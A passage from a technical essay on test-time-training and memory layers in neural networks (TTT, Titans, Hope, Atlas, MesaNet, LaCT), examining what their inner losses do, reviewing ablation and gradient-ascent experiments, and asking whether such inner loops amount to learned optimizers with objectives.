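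The replication did not match the original results in forecasting the temperature of electrical transformers. The memory's mean squared error was 0.487, compared with 0.420 in the Titans paper. The memory beat both baselines, but one of them, iTransformer, also did worse than in the original paper (0.493 against 0.454), so part of the gap may come from the experimental setup instead of the memory.

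Di Nepi and colleagues also froze everything in a trained network except the memory weights, then trained those weights on a large set of new articles with the associative loss. Fifty passes over the data changed accuracy only in the fourth decimal place, and further training slowly lowered it. They attribute this to the frozen projections no longer fitting the changed memory. Normally the memory learns from one text and then resets, but the experiment still shows that more training on the inner loss does not necessarily improve the network's predictions.

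None of this tests the main claim about long texts, because limited hardware kept their sequences to 512 tokens or fewer. The results at hundreds of thousands or millions of tokens still rest on the original group's work.

### "Surprise" and "memory" as names

Google's post compares the gradient to human surprise, but the inner loss compares M(kₜ) with vₜ, both of which the layer computes from the same input after it has arrived, without forecasting the next word. The loss can therefore be small for a word that the language model considered very unlikely, or large for a predictable one. The post also treats a large gradient as a sign that an input is important, as when a picture of a banana peel appears while a model is summarizing a financial report. But a string of random digits can produce large errors whether or not any later question depends on it.

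The inner loop can reduce surprise only by learning what to expect, not by avoiding unfamiliar text. Each step adjusts the fast weights while holding the key and value fixed, and the update rule has no variable for which token comes next. The memory's output can influence what the network writes, and hence what it reads next, but the inner gradient does not include this effect. The step would therefore be the same even if different weights would lead to easier text later. The rule also does not reward large gradients, so the module has no counterpart to curiosity.

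"Memory" is also a loose term. M holds only weights, not a list of events, and its output for any query reflects many overlapping updates. Pan and Behrouz call reconstructing values from keys a "surrogate for useful memory", because a later query need not match any stored key. The "long-term" memory lasts for only one text, while the "persistent" memory is the part that never changes in use. *ATLAS* uses the phrase "test time memorization" instead of "test-time training", because typically no skill carries over once the memory is cleared.

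### Changes to the loss and optimizer in Miras and Atlas

*It's All Connected* introduced Miras, a framework that treats the memory's structure, the loss, the forgetting term and the optimizer as separate choices. It describes forgetting as a penalty that can take many forms, and derives three new layers. Moneta replaces the squares in both the loss and the penalty with other powers. Memora keeps the squared error but uses a penalty that makes the weights behave like probabilities. Yaad uses the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. Above a threshold, a larger error therefore doesn't produce a larger update to a linear memory. This limits the effect of the most "surprising" tokens, which the analogy with human memory would favor. According to Google's post, all three layers outperformed Gated DeltaNet and a Transformer of similar size.

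Atlas changes which tokens the loss covers. Each update reduces the error on the last c tokens together:

Σ γᵢ ‖M(kᵢ) − vᵢ‖², for i from t − c + 1 to t

The slow weights set each γᵢ from the input, so the layer can leave out irrelevant tokens in the window. Atlas also replaces ordinary gradient descent with Muon, the optimizer that LaCT uses, and expands the keys with products of their entries so that the memory can hold more associations. Its accuracy on BABILong stayed above 80% at 10 million tokens, where the accuracy of Titans declined. A version called OmegaNet has the wider loss and the expanded keys but not Muon. At 1.3 billion parameters, OmegaNet's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 14.91, compared with 14.97 for Atlas and 15.60 for Titans, so on this measure the improvement did not come from the optimizer.

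## What the designer fixes in the inner loss and what training chooses

The designer chooses the form of the inner loss, ‖f(k; W) − v‖², which measures the squared error between a prediction and a target. The outer loop learns the projections that produce the keys k and values v, the starting weights, and the step sizes and gates. Two layers that both minimize this reconstruction error can therefore learn quite different things from the same text.

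Sun and colleagues made this division on purpose. They call the self-supervised task arguably the most important part of the method, because it determines which features the fast weights learn from a text. In their simplest version, the inner model reconstructed a token vector from a corrupted copy. They then made the corruption a learned projection, the key. Since not everything in a token may be worth remembering, they also replaced the reconstruction target, the full vector, with another learned projection, the value. Each setting of the key, value and query matrices gives a different reconstruction task, and they describe the outer loop as "selecting a task from this family", which it does based on how well the whole network predicts the next token.

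The Titans paper (Behrouz et al.) likewise calls the key and value matrices hyperparameters of the inner loss. The inner loop uses them without updating them, much as ordinary training uses a learning rate that a programmer has set.

### A choice the inner loss cannot make

Suppose one entry of a token's vector stands for a character in a novel and another for the character's profession. If the key matrix copies the first entry and the value matrix copies the second, the inner task is to produce the profession from the character. If we swap the matrices, the task is to produce the character from the profession, but the formula for the loss stays the same.

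The inner loss does not favor one target over another. Suppose a memory has a single weight that starts at 0, the step size is 1/2, and the key and query both equal 1. One gradient step sets the weight equal to the value, so the error drops to zero and the layer outputs the value. If the value is 2 but the network would predict the next token best with an output of 3, the outer gradient will change the value matrix so that the value moves toward 3. The inner step brings the error to zero both before and after this change.

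The outer loop does not reward a low inner loss in itself. If the value matrix were all zeros and a linear memory also started at zero, the inner loss would be zero on every text without any learning. Training does not favor this setting, because the layer would always return zero and contribute nothing to prediction.

The starting weights W₀, which all texts share, also hold content. If the step size were close to zero, the fast weights would stay near W₀ and the layer would act like an ordinary frozen layer. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) uses this to convert existing models, by taking a trained network's frozen layers as the starting weights of new memories. A memory's output can therefore come partly from the training data and partly from the current text, and the inner loss accounts only for the part that comes from the current text.

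### Form and content in four designs

Designs differ in how much of the inner loss the designer fixes and how much training chooses. While reading the input, the Hope architecture from *Nested Learning* also updates the modules that produce keys and values. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) proposed end-to-end TTT, which uses next-token prediction as the inner loss.

| Design | Fixed by the designers | Learned by the outer loop | Updated during a text |
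|---|---|---|---|
| TTT layer | Squared error between prediction and value; linear projections; plain gradient steps | Key, value and query projections; starting weights; rule for each token's step size | Weights of the inner model |
| Titans | Squared error; gradient steps with momentum and forgetting | Projections; starting weights; rules for step size, momentum and forgetting; persistent tokens | Memory weights and the running total of past updates |
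| Hope's self-modifying memory | Squared error; update rule; shape and number of modules | Query projection; starting weights of every module | Main memory and the modules that produce keys, values, step sizes and gates |
| End-to-end TTT | Next-token prediction loss | Starting weights, trained on the same loss | Fast weights |

In a TTT layer, Titans and Hope, the network computes the value that serves as the inner loop's target, so training can change what the inner loop learns to produce. End-to-end TTT instead uses the actual next token as the target, which the slow weights can't change, so the outer loop can only find starting weights from which the inner steps predict well.

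### The slow weights as a teacher

The slow weights supply the inner model with examples and correct answers, as people do for a model in ordinary supervised learning. Earlier layers first turn each token into a vector that reflects its context. The TTT layer's projections then turn this vector into an input (the key) and a correct answer (the value), and another learned rule determines how much the inner model changes in response.

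Sun and colleagues compute the step size as

η(x) = η_base · σ(θ_lr · x)

where θ_lr is a learned vector and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. They set η_base to 1 for TTT-Linear and 0.1 for TTT-MLP. If θ_lr · x is 4 for one token and −4 for another, the first token's step size is about 55 times the second's.

The slow weights can also control what the memory learns through the keys and values, though less directly. A linear memory changes in proportion to its error v − Wk, so a token has more influence if the slow weights give it an unusually large value, and less if they give it a value close to what the memory already returns for its key. A key close to zero also reduces the update, except in Titans, where all keys have the same length.

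The form of the loss puts few limits on what a value can represent. It has to be a linear projection of the vector at that position, but earlier layers can put anything they are able to compute into that vector. A value might encode what a word means in its sentence or a guess about how the passage will continue. In an agent, it might encode an estimate of future reward. The inner loop would reduce the squared error on any of them in the same way, so the word "reconstruction" does not tell us that the memory stores only a record of the input. (Whether a target that training has selected like this is a mesa-objective is a further question.)

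Unlike a good teacher, a TTT layer does not adjust the lesson to what the student already knows. It computes the key, value and step size from the token's vector without using its own fast weights, W. The current W affects the update only through the error v − Wk. Memories in earlier layers can indirectly affect the key, value and step size, because their outputs help form the token's vector, but the matrices that compute these quantities stay fixed throughout a text.

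### Hope's self-referential memory

Hope removes that last restriction. In Titans, "the writer is still largely fixed", as the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* puts it: training determines how the network forms keys and values and how strongly it updates. Hope replaces most of these frozen rules with small networks that have fast weights of their own:

kₜ = M_k(xₜ),  vₜ = M_v(xₜ),  ηₜ = M_η(xₜ),  αₜ = M_α(xₜ)

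Here ηₜ is the step size and αₜ is the share of the old weights that a module keeps (in the Titans formula, α was the share it removed). A separate main memory takes the query and returns the layer's output. Every module starts each text from weights the outer loop learned.

If these modules are to learn in use, each needs a target. Behrouz and colleagues first consider using the same value vₜ as the target for all of them. This lets every module adapt to the text, but they wanted a model that also takes part in deciding how it changes. In the final design, each module M runs the shared value through itself to produce its own target:

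v̂ₜ = M(vₜ)

It then learns to produce this target from the key, with the loss ‖M(kₜ) − v̂ₜ‖². For a linear module, the full update is

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁(αₜI − ηₜkₜkₜᵀ) − ηₜ∇ℓ

The last term is the usual gradient step. The bracket shrinks the old weights and removes part of the module's current response to the key. Behrouz and colleagues call this rule Delta Gradient Descent. Neighboring tokens are strongly correlated, unlike the shuffled examples in ordinary training, so they wanted each update to depend on what the module already stores.

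A simplified example shows how a self-generated target changes the learning problem. Suppose a module is a single number m, the key is 1, the value is 3, the step size is 0.1, and there are no shrinking terms. If the target is the value itself, a module at m = 2 moves to 2.2 and a module at m = −2 moves to −1, so both get closer to 3. If each module generates its own target, the module at 2 gets a target of 6 and moves to 2.8, while the module at −2 gets a target of −6 and moves to −2.8, so the same token moves them further apart.

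Hope's actual modules are less prone to this. Each is a two-layer network that adds its input back to its output, so its target is the shared value plus a correction. The shrinking terms also limit growth. But the shared value and the correction both come from modules that the inner loop is changing. We could in principle work out the task that a TTT layer's inner loop will face on a given text by reading the slow weights, but for Hope we would also have to run the model up to the point we care about, because the task depends on what the modules have learned so far.

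The designers still fix a good deal:

- the squared-error loss and the update rule;
- the number of modules and their two-layer shape;
- the use of one key, one step size and one gate for all modules;
- the chunk lengths, since for the sake of speed the modules compute new keys, values and step sizes from weights that change only between chunks.

The outer loop trains the query projection, which is then frozen. It also trains every module's starting weights, so ordinary training determines where the self-modification starts and strongly influences its result.

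Hope can change the targets and strength of its updates, but it cannot replace squared error with another loss or gradient descent with another procedure. The abstract's statement that the model modifies itself by "learning its own update algorithm" should therefore be read narrowly. Hope's equations contain a loop in which the module that produces the step sizes is itself trained with those step sizes. Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* contrasts the two levels of parameter updates in Titans with "unbounded levels of in-context learning" in Hope, but the equations don't contain an endless stack of learners.

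Updating the modules in use does appear to help. Behrouz and colleagues changed one component of Hope at a time and measured average perplexity and accuracy on reasoning tests:

| Version | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full Hope | 12.24 | 58.1 |
| Key projection frozen after training | 13.77 | 56.9 |
| Value projection frozen after training | 13.90 | 55.1 |
| Query projection frozen after training | 12.19 | 57.4 |
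| Plain gradient descent instead of the delta version | 13.41 | 56.5 |
| No slower-updating memory blocks | 13.04 | 57.3 |

Freezing the value projection worsened both measures the most, which suggests that being able to revise the targets is especially useful. The query row is hard to interpret because Hope, as the paper describes it, already has a frozen query projection. The table has no row for the modules that set step sizes and gates. The scores also don't show what the self-generated targets came to represent, which would matter more for the question of goals than a gain in perplexity.

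### Reconstruction memories inside agents

A language model's task is to predict text, and its memory stores text, so the memory's contents are hard to separate from the task. The distinction is easier to make in agents, because they have actions and rewards. Two projects have put these memories into networks trained by offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded episodes.

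Both build on the Decision Transformer, which treats an episode as a sequence of observation, action and return-to-go tokens. The return-to-go is the total reward from the current step to the end of the episode. During training, the network learns to predict the recorded action from the preceding tokens. At test time, the user enters a desired return at the start, and the network produces actions like those that accompanied such returns in the data.

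Decision Titan adds a Titans memory to this design. Waide and Lieck kept the squared-error inner loss and trained the rest of the network to predict actions. For the instruction-repeating task, the data were 10,000 episodes from a hand-written program that never made a mistake. Each error lowered the score by one point, so a perfect episode scored 0. Attention covered only five time steps, and the memory returned to its learned starting weights at the beginning of every episode.

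In the simplest test, the agent had to remember one of two directions for six steps. A Decision Transformer with the same attention window did no better than guessing, while Decision Titan reached a perfect score. In a harder test, the best version trained on waits of up to 100 steps and repeated ten instructions perfectly after a wait of 175.

In another experiment directly relevant to the role of the slow weights, the agent received up to ten instructions, each with ten possibilities, and had to repeat them in order. In one version, each instruction came with a number, which the agent saw again when it had to repeat that instruction. Every configuration scored 0. In another version, the agent received only a single signal to start repeating, and the average score fell to between −5.6 and −5.8, compared with −9 for guessing.

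The inner loss and the update rule were the same in both versions. Waide and Lieck attribute the difference to the projections, which the outer loop has to learn so that the later query resembles the earlier key. It can build both from identifying numbers. A single signal does not identify the next instruction, so the current input has no obvious feature that could point to the right key. Without such a feature, the outer loop failed to give the working inner loop a usable task.

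*DRDT3* (Huang, Wu and Boulet, 2025) combines a linear TTT layer with attention in a module that roughly predicts the next action. A diffusion model then refines the prediction by removing noise in five steps. The TTT layer's inner loss is the usual reconstruction loss. The outer loss adds two terms, one for the distance between the rough prediction and the recorded action and one for the diffusion model's errors in estimating noise.

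On nine simulated movement tasks, the full system averaged 83.6, compared with 74.7 for the Decision Transformer. Most of this gain came from the diffusion model. With the TTT layer but without diffusion, the agent averaged 75.8 and scored below the Decision Transformer on three of the nine tasks. The Decision Transformer's scores came from earlier publications. The tasks were also a poor test of the memory, since the module received only the last six time steps and its attention covered all of them.

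None of the inner or outer losses contains a term for reward. Both outer losses train the network to reproduce recorded data, and reward enters as an input through the return-to-go tokens. For example, Huang and colleagues start an evaluation by scaling the highest return in the data and giving the result to the agent as its desired return. The connection between a requested return and the actions that follow must come from the outer loop, because only the outer loop scores actions.

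Decision Titan shows that an agent's goal can sit partly in its memory, not only in the slow weights. The instructions its memory stores are facts about the start of the episode, but they also determine what the agent will do at the end. If someone overwrote a stored "left" with "right", the agent would presumably turn right, with no change to the slow weights. A return-to-go token could pass through the memory in the same way, as one more vector to reconstruct. In such an agent, outer training would produce the general habit of following instructions, while the fast weights would hold the particular instructions for this episode.

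The starting weights complicate this division further. They belong to the memory, but the outer loop trains them on action prediction, so they could also hold part of the habit. A control experiment by Waide and Lieck gives some indirect evidence on how much an agent needs the memory for general competence. They trained agents with and without it on simulated running and hopping tasks that require no long-term recall, and the scores were nearly the same (3,880 with the memory and 3,872 without it on the expert data for the one-legged hopper). Agents evidently don't need the fast weights to learn such behavior. But the networks were trained separately, and one with a memory might still use it for something that a network without one does in its other layers.

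A more direct test would be to copy the fast weights from one episode into another just before the agent has to repeat its instructions. If the agent then correctly carried out the instructions from the first episode, the memory would hold the specific aims and the rest of the network would hold the ability to act on them.

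## Whether the inner loss explains what the layer does

In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, a study at NVIDIA, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) conclude that TTT layers do not memorize key-value pairs at test time, and that the inner loop is a complicated way of computing a learned form of linear attention. In their tests, storing values under keys more accurately did not help the network, and storing them wrongly did not hurt it. Both effects would be expected if the layers worked by storing values under keys.

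This conclusion may not extend to TTT-Linear, Titans and the delta-rule layers, because their inner loss is a squared error, while the inner loss in the tested layers is a dot product.

### Better inner loss, worse predictions

The study used three models. Two are versions of LaCT, which updates its fast weights once per large chunk. One of these is a language model with 760 million parameters, and the other is a model with 114 million parameters that renders a scene from new camera positions, given two pictures of it. The third is ViTTT, an image classifier with 90 million parameters.

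Liu and colleagues first ran the inner loops of trained models for more gradient steps than in training, keeping the slow weights fixed. The extra steps lowered the inner loss, but results got steadily worse in both language modeling and rendering.

Next, they replaced gradient descent on the inner loss with gradient ascent. They trained these models from scratch so that the slow weights could adapt to the change. In another experiment, they read the memory with the key instead of the query.

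| Version | Language model: perplexity (lower is better) | Rendering: match to the real image, in decibels (higher is better) | Classifier: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61 |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18 |

Gradient ascent raised the inner loss, yet the networks performed about as well as before. Liu and colleagues also plotted the keys and queries of a trained rendering model and found that the two lie in different regions. The memory learns from keys but then receives queries, so the researchers doubt that its outputs can be reliable retrievals.

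The evidence about queries is weaker than it looks. In the language version of LaCT, the queries in a chunk read a memory that has not yet learned from that chunk. A key used as a query would therefore still retrieve whatever the layer had stored under similar keys earlier in the text. The swap shows that the layer can do without a separate query projection, but the layer could still be looking things up. The three measures in the table also reflect average prediction quality and don't test whether a layer can find one particular item. In Decision Titan, where the task was to recall particular instructions, performance depended heavily on whether the outer loop could learn queries that matched the keys.

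### One gradient step in the form of linear attention

Liu and colleagues explain their results with a theorem about inner models whose last layer is linear and has no bias. Such a model has the form f(x) = Wφ(x), where W is the last layer's weight matrix and φ is all the layers before it. If the memory has only one linear layer, φ(x) = x.

Suppose the inner loop takes one step on a key k to reduce some loss L. By the chain rule, the gradient for W is the product of two vectors, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's output and the input to the last layer:

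∇_W L = (∂L/∂f) φ(k)ᵀ

A step of size η therefore gives

W′ = W + g φ(k)ᵀ,  with g = −η ∂L/∂f

The same step may change the earlier layers, so that φ becomes φ′. Running the query through the updated model gives the layer's output:

o = W′φ′(q) = (W + g φ(k)ᵀ) φ′(q)

Linear attention computes (S + vkᵀ)q, where S is the matrix stored so far. The two formulas match if we take W as the stored matrix, φ(k) as the key, g as the value and φ′(q) as the query. Each further token adds another product to the sum. Momentum preserves this form, because adding an old gradient again only multiplies that token's g by a larger number.

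However, "linear attention" has a broad meaning in the theorem. There, φ(k) and g can both depend on what the layer has already stored, whereas a token's key and value in ordinary linear attention do not. DeltaNet fits the same form, although it compares each new value with what its memory returns and corrects the difference. The equivalence also works in the other direction, since Behrouz and colleagues describe linear attention as an inner optimization, with the training of its projections as the outer one. The theorem therefore can't settle whether a layer is optimizing anything, because that depends on what g contains.

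### Why a flipped sign does no harm in LaCT

LaCT's inner loss is −f(k)ᵀv. Its slope with respect to the output is −v, so g = ηv, and the layer writes the value regardless of what the memory already returns for that key. The squared error ‖f(k) − v‖² instead gives g = 2η(v − f(k)), so the layer writes a correction. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (2026) calls the first kind of write additive and the second corrective.

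Gradient ascent flips the sign of g. In LaCT this turns ηv into −ηv, and the outer loop can undo the change by learning a value matrix with the opposite sign. The same trick works for the earlier layers of the inner model. The whole loss is proportional to v, so negating v reverses the gradient for every fast weight at once. A reversed layer with negated values then computes exactly what the original layer computed. (If the network also uses the values elsewhere, or passes them through a nonlinear function, other slow weights have to make up the difference.)

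This makes the ascent result much less surprising. Value matrices normally start from random numbers that are as likely to be positive as negative, so neither ascent nor descent should have an advantage in training. The improvement from 16.43 to 16.19 is probably variation between training runs. The table gives a single figure for each version, and if a difference of this size can arise by chance, the 16.18 for the key swap isn't a real improvement either.

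With a squared error, the sign does matter. In the earlier example of a single weight W that learns the value 2 and then 5 for the same key, gradient descent ended at 5 and linear attention at 7. If we reverse the steps and negate the values, each update becomes

W′ = 2W + v

and the memory goes to 2 and then to 9. If the key came up a third time, the layer would double the 9 too. It now amplifies its old content where it used to erase it, and no choice of values can prevent this, because the doubling comes from the term in W.

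Song and Chen (2026), in *One Token, Many Lessons*, give the general rule for delta-rule layers. If the layer corrects its error with update rate β, the error on the current pair after the step is

(1 − β‖k‖²)

times the error before it. The error shrinks as long as β‖k‖² lies between 0 and 2. Reversing the step makes β negative, so the factor exceeds 1 and every step enlarges the error. A network might contain the damage by learning very small step sizes or strong forgetting, but it would give up the correction that distinguishes these layers from linear attention.

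LaCT and ViTTT both use the dot product, so the ascent experiments provide no evidence about TTT-Linear, Titans or the delta-rule layers in models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. Titans and Atlas meet the conditions of the theorem, and Liu and colleagues expect their results to extend to both but tested neither. Meeting the conditions also isn't enough to make the sign harmless, because that depends on the dot product as well. The layers of Sun and colleagues don't strictly meet the conditions, since they normalize the output of the last matrix before the loss compares it with the value. The study did not cover end-to-end TTT, where the outer loop cannot negate the target because the target is the actual next token.

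### Taking the layer apart

If LaCT's inner loop only computes a form of linear attention, most of its components should be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues removed them one at a time until only plain linear attention was left. Each row of the table includes all the changes above it, and a dash means the change does not apply to that model.

| Change | Language model: perplexity | Rendering: decibels | Classifier: accuracy (%) |
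|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Update only the last layer of the inner model | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63 |
| Remove weight normalization | 16.31 | 25.93 | – |
| Replace the multi-layer inner model with one matrix | 16.23 | 25.71 | 79.39 |
| Remove learned step sizes | 16.12 | 25.70 | – |
| Remove momentum | 15.97 | – | – |
| Remove Muon (in the classifier, gradient normalization) | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54 |

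In their introduction, Liu and colleagues put the language model's advantage over linear attention at 0.87 perplexity, the difference between the best variant (15.93) and the simplest (16.80). Fully reducing the original LaCT layer to linear attention raises perplexity by only 0.37, which they round to 0.4 later in the paper. Both figures are correct, but 0.87 is the better estimate of what an inner loop can add, because the original layer updates all the layers of the inner model, which worsens its perplexity.

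Removing Muon accounts for nearly all of the 0.87 rise in perplexity. It raised perplexity by 0.83, while the four changes from weight normalization to momentum moved it from 15.93 to 15.97 in total. In text, many keys point in similar directions, so a plain sum stores those directions repeatedly, and Muon counteracts this. At least one part of the inner optimizer therefore helps the language model, although Muon made no difference to rendering, where the multi-layer inner model mattered more.

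The simplification also lets the layer add up the tokens' contributions in parallel instead of one after another when only the inner model's last layer changes and there is no normalization. This made the layer up to four times as fast at inference. With just the first two changes, the whole network trained 1.19 times as fast.

### Solving the inner problem completely

The opposite experiment is to make the inner loop a much better optimizer and train the network with it. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, built a layer that does not settle for one gradient step. At every token, it finds the linear memory W with the smallest possible loss on the whole text so far:

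½ Σ ζᵢ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + a penalty on large weights

The factors ζᵢ, which the slow weights control through a forget gate, make older tokens count for less. Because the memory is linear and the error is squared, the minimum has an exact formula:

W = G(H + Λ)⁻¹,  with G = Σ ζᵢvᵢkᵢᵀ and H = Σ ζᵢkᵢkᵢᵀ

G is the running sum that linear attention stores. H is a second running sum, which records how the keys overlap, and Λ comes from the penalty. (The layer also has learned input gates, which scale each token's contribution to both sums.)

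In the earlier example of overlapping keys, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) with the values 2 and 5, linear attention returned 5 and 6.2, and online descent returned 4.28 and 5. With no fading and a negligible penalty, the exact solution is W = (2, 4.75), which returns 2 and 5. If the same key instead appears first with the value 2 and later with 5, no memory can fit both. The exact solution then returns their average, 3.5, while online descent returns 5. When a text corrects an earlier statement, the latest value may be the more useful answer even though returning it gives a higher total loss, so the layer needs the forget gate to benefit from solving for the weights exactly.

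MesaNet computes its output as G(H + Λ)⁻¹q. It finds (H + Λ)⁻¹q with conjugate gradient, an iterative solver that takes 30 steps per token in the main experiments. With zero steps, the query is unchanged and the layer becomes gated linear attention. With 30 steps, the layer is still linear attention, but with a modified query. A layer can therefore have the form of linear attention and also solve an optimization problem to its optimum.

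Von Oswald and colleagues compared models with 1 billion parameters that had the same architecture, data and data order and differed only in this kind of layer. They tuned the learning rate separately for each model. On held-out text from the training collection, MesaNet reached a perplexity of 10.83, compared with 10.89 for Gated DeltaNet, 10.99 for gated linear attention and 11.01 for DeltaNet. On tests of recalling information from the context, MesaNet scored 41.8%, compared with 40.5% for DeltaNet, 39.6% for gated linear attention and 52.3% for a Transformer.

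The solver also has to find an accurate solution when the model is in use. When von Oswald and colleagues cut the number of steps equally everywhere, predictions got worse, especially late in the text. But when they let the solver stop as soon as it was accurate enough, an average of about nine steps did as well as 30. The predictions therefore depended on the accuracy of the solution, and the number of steps mattered only for reaching it. By contrast, LaCT's loss has no minimum, so each extra step keeps changing the memory.

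*Gated KalmaNet* (Peng, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) provides independent support. Its layer also minimizes a squared error over the whole past, but with a different solver and a penalty that adapts to the data. It outperformed Mamba 2, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, with a relative improvement of at least 10% on retrieval and question answering with up to 128,000 tokens. Peng and colleagues also report being unable to train the public MesaNet code in various settings without numerical failures, so part of the difficulty lies in solving the problem reliably at the low precision of modern chips. The amount of computation is another obstacle, since it grows in proportion to the number of solver steps (*Preconditioned DeltaNet*, 2026).

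### Whether the two findings conflict

The measurements from LaCT and MesaNet are compatible. Liu and colleagues reversed an additive write, and the learned values can compensate for that reversal. Von Oswald and colleagues improved a corrective write, and no change to the values could make a plain sum behave like their exact solution. MesaNet's objective cannot be reversed in the same way because the squared error has no maximum.

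The results agree in places. Both architectures did worse when the inner loop ran for a different number of steps than in training and this changed its result. Liu and colleagues attribute the harm from extra steps to this mismatch. The experiment therefore cannot show that the inner loss is irrelevant, because almost any change to a trained network's computation can hurt it, even one that would have helped if the network had trained with it. Muon and MesaNet's solver also affect the memory in a similar way, since both reduce the influence of directions that many keys share.

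The disagreement is about interpretation. "Secretly linear attention" describes LaCT well after the simplifications, when the layer adds each value to a store regardless of what the store already contains. For MesaNet, the description omits the most important part, the inner loss, which determines which of the many possible memories the layer uses. This omission also matters, though less, for layers that take one corrective step per token or small batch, as the large gain that Sun and colleagues got from mini-batches suggests.

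Even so, solving the inner problem improves ordinary language modeling only modestly. MesaNet, which solves it almost exactly, has a perplexity 0.16 lower than gated linear attention, which does not solve it. The plain sum with a forget gate already provides most of what these layers contribute.

### When a lower inner loss helps

Whether a lower inner loss helps depends on how closely the inner problem resembles the task. In *GradMem* (Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues, 2026), the two are very similar. The model reads a list of key-value pairs, compresses it into eight vectors by gradient descent, and then answers questions without seeing the list again. The inner loss is the whole model's error in reproducing the list from those vectors. With 96 pairs, models trained and tested with one gradient step answered 32.6% of questions correctly, while those trained and tested with five steps answered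 88.4% correctly. Some trained models improved further when they took more steps than in training, which is the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the inner loss was lower.

Even there, the inner loss was not enough to explain what the layer did. Kuratov and colleagues also trained a version whose outer loop did not account for how the slow weights affect the inner steps. With eight pairs and one step, its accuracy was 12.9%, compared with 99.7% for the full method. Both versions used the same inner loss, but only the full method was trained to make its gradient steps useful.

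*MemDLM* (2026) reports the reverse pattern in a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in many positions over several passes. Increasing the steps in one stage of the inner loop from two to three to four steadily lowered the training loss, but the score on a test of finding facts in long documents fell from 0.684 to 0.644 to 0.590.

A study of tables gives the clearest evidence that a better solution to the inner problem need not improve predictions. In *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning*, Schnurr, Sarnthein and colleagues (2026) trained networks that read the labeled rows of a table and predict the label of a new row. One network computed the exact solution to its layers' squared-error problem (with a penalty on large weights), much like MesaNet. It beat linear attention and stayed stable on long tables. But a DeltaNet modified so that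 its step sizes shrink over time and all queries read the final memory matched this network on synthetic data and did significantly better on a benchmark of real tables. If DeltaNet worked well only because it approximates the exact solution, using that solution instead should have helped.

Schnurr and colleagues then froze the slow weights of a trained DeltaNet and adjusted only its fast weights, using gradient descent on the network's final prediction error for the labeled rows. On the five largest real tables, this raised the average score from 0.861 to 0.890, where 1 would be a perfect ranking of the classes. A network with full softmax attention scored 0.879. So with the same slow weights, some fast weights worked much better for the task than those the inner loop had found. Some of the gain may come from allowing many passes over the data, but the fast weights that best fit the keys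 and values are evidently not always the ones that give the best predictions.

### The argument from reversed gradients

A system that pursues an objective should do worse if we make it move away from that objective. In the ascent experiment, LaCT does equally well when its inner loop climbs the inner loss, so the inner loss is a poor candidate for LaCT's goal.

The conclusion is right about LaCT, but the argument as it stands would also rule out objectives in systems that have them. Consider a chess program that learns to score positions and picks the move that leads to the highest score. Suppose we change it to pick the lowest score and retrain the scoring function from scratch on the results of games. It will learn to give winning positions low scores and will play as well as before. It would be wrong to infer that the original program had no objective. Both versions search for winning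 positions, and the learned scoring function determines whether those positions get high or low scores.

The learned values in LaCT play the same role as the scoring function. When the outer loop negates them, the reversed inner loop climbs the loss −f(k)ᵀv but still moves toward storing what the network needs. The experiment shows that the layer's goal can't be inferred from this formula, since the formula works equally well with either sign. The slow weights determine that goal, as they determine what the keys and values represent.

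A better reason to doubt that LaCT's inner loop pursues a goal is that an additive write does not depend on whether the memory's output is correct. In the simplified version with a single matrix and no Muon, the layer adds the same product to the memory whether the memory already returns the right value, the wrong one or nothing. The chess program, by contrast, compares moves and would choose differently if the rules gave them different consequences. A squared-error layer falls between these cases. Its updates shrink as its answers improve, so it does move toward a target, but the target is a vector the network has already computed from the current input.

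Flipping the sign of the inner updates in a trained model, without retraining it, would be a different test. If the model's predictions stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that the inner updates contribute little. If the predictions got much worse, that would show that the later layers depend on the memory being in the form they learned to read. They would depend on it in this way whether or not the layer's function was to minimize the inner loss.

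None of this shows whether the whole network has goals. The outer loop trained the ascent and descent versions of the language model on the same next-token objective, and they predicted text about equally well. Any tendency produced by this training could arise in either version. Suppose an agent like Decision Titan had an additive memory and stored the instruction "turn left". With a reversed inner loop and negated values, its memory would hold the same numbers, and it would still turn left. To learn whether it turns left because of where the turn leads, we would have to change the destination and see whether the agent adapts.

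## Optimizers that transformers develop without being given one

Ordinary Transformers are built without an inner loop, yet large language models can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt while their weights stay fixed, an ability called in-context learning. One explanation is that training leaves a learning algorithm in the network's weights, and the network runs it as it processes the prompt. A TTT layer would then be a designed version of something Transformers already do. The learned version would be closer to what Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, because training would have found both the optimizer and its objective.

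### One attention layer as one gradient step

The clearest evidence comes from very small networks. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023, first posted in 2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues gave such networks example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), followed by a new x whose y the network had to predict. All the pairs in a sequence followed one linear rule, y = Wx, but W changed from sequence to sequence, so the network could learn it only from the examples.

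A regression program could start from a guess W₀ and take one gradient step on the average squared error over the N examples:

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

A gradient step on W₀ changes the model's prediction for the new x by ΔW x. A linear attention layer can produce the same change. Its key matrix copies xᵢ out of each token, its query matrix copies the new x, its value matrix computes the error W₀xᵢ − yᵢ, and an output matrix multiplies the sum by −η/N. The layer computes what the updated W would predict without storing that W.

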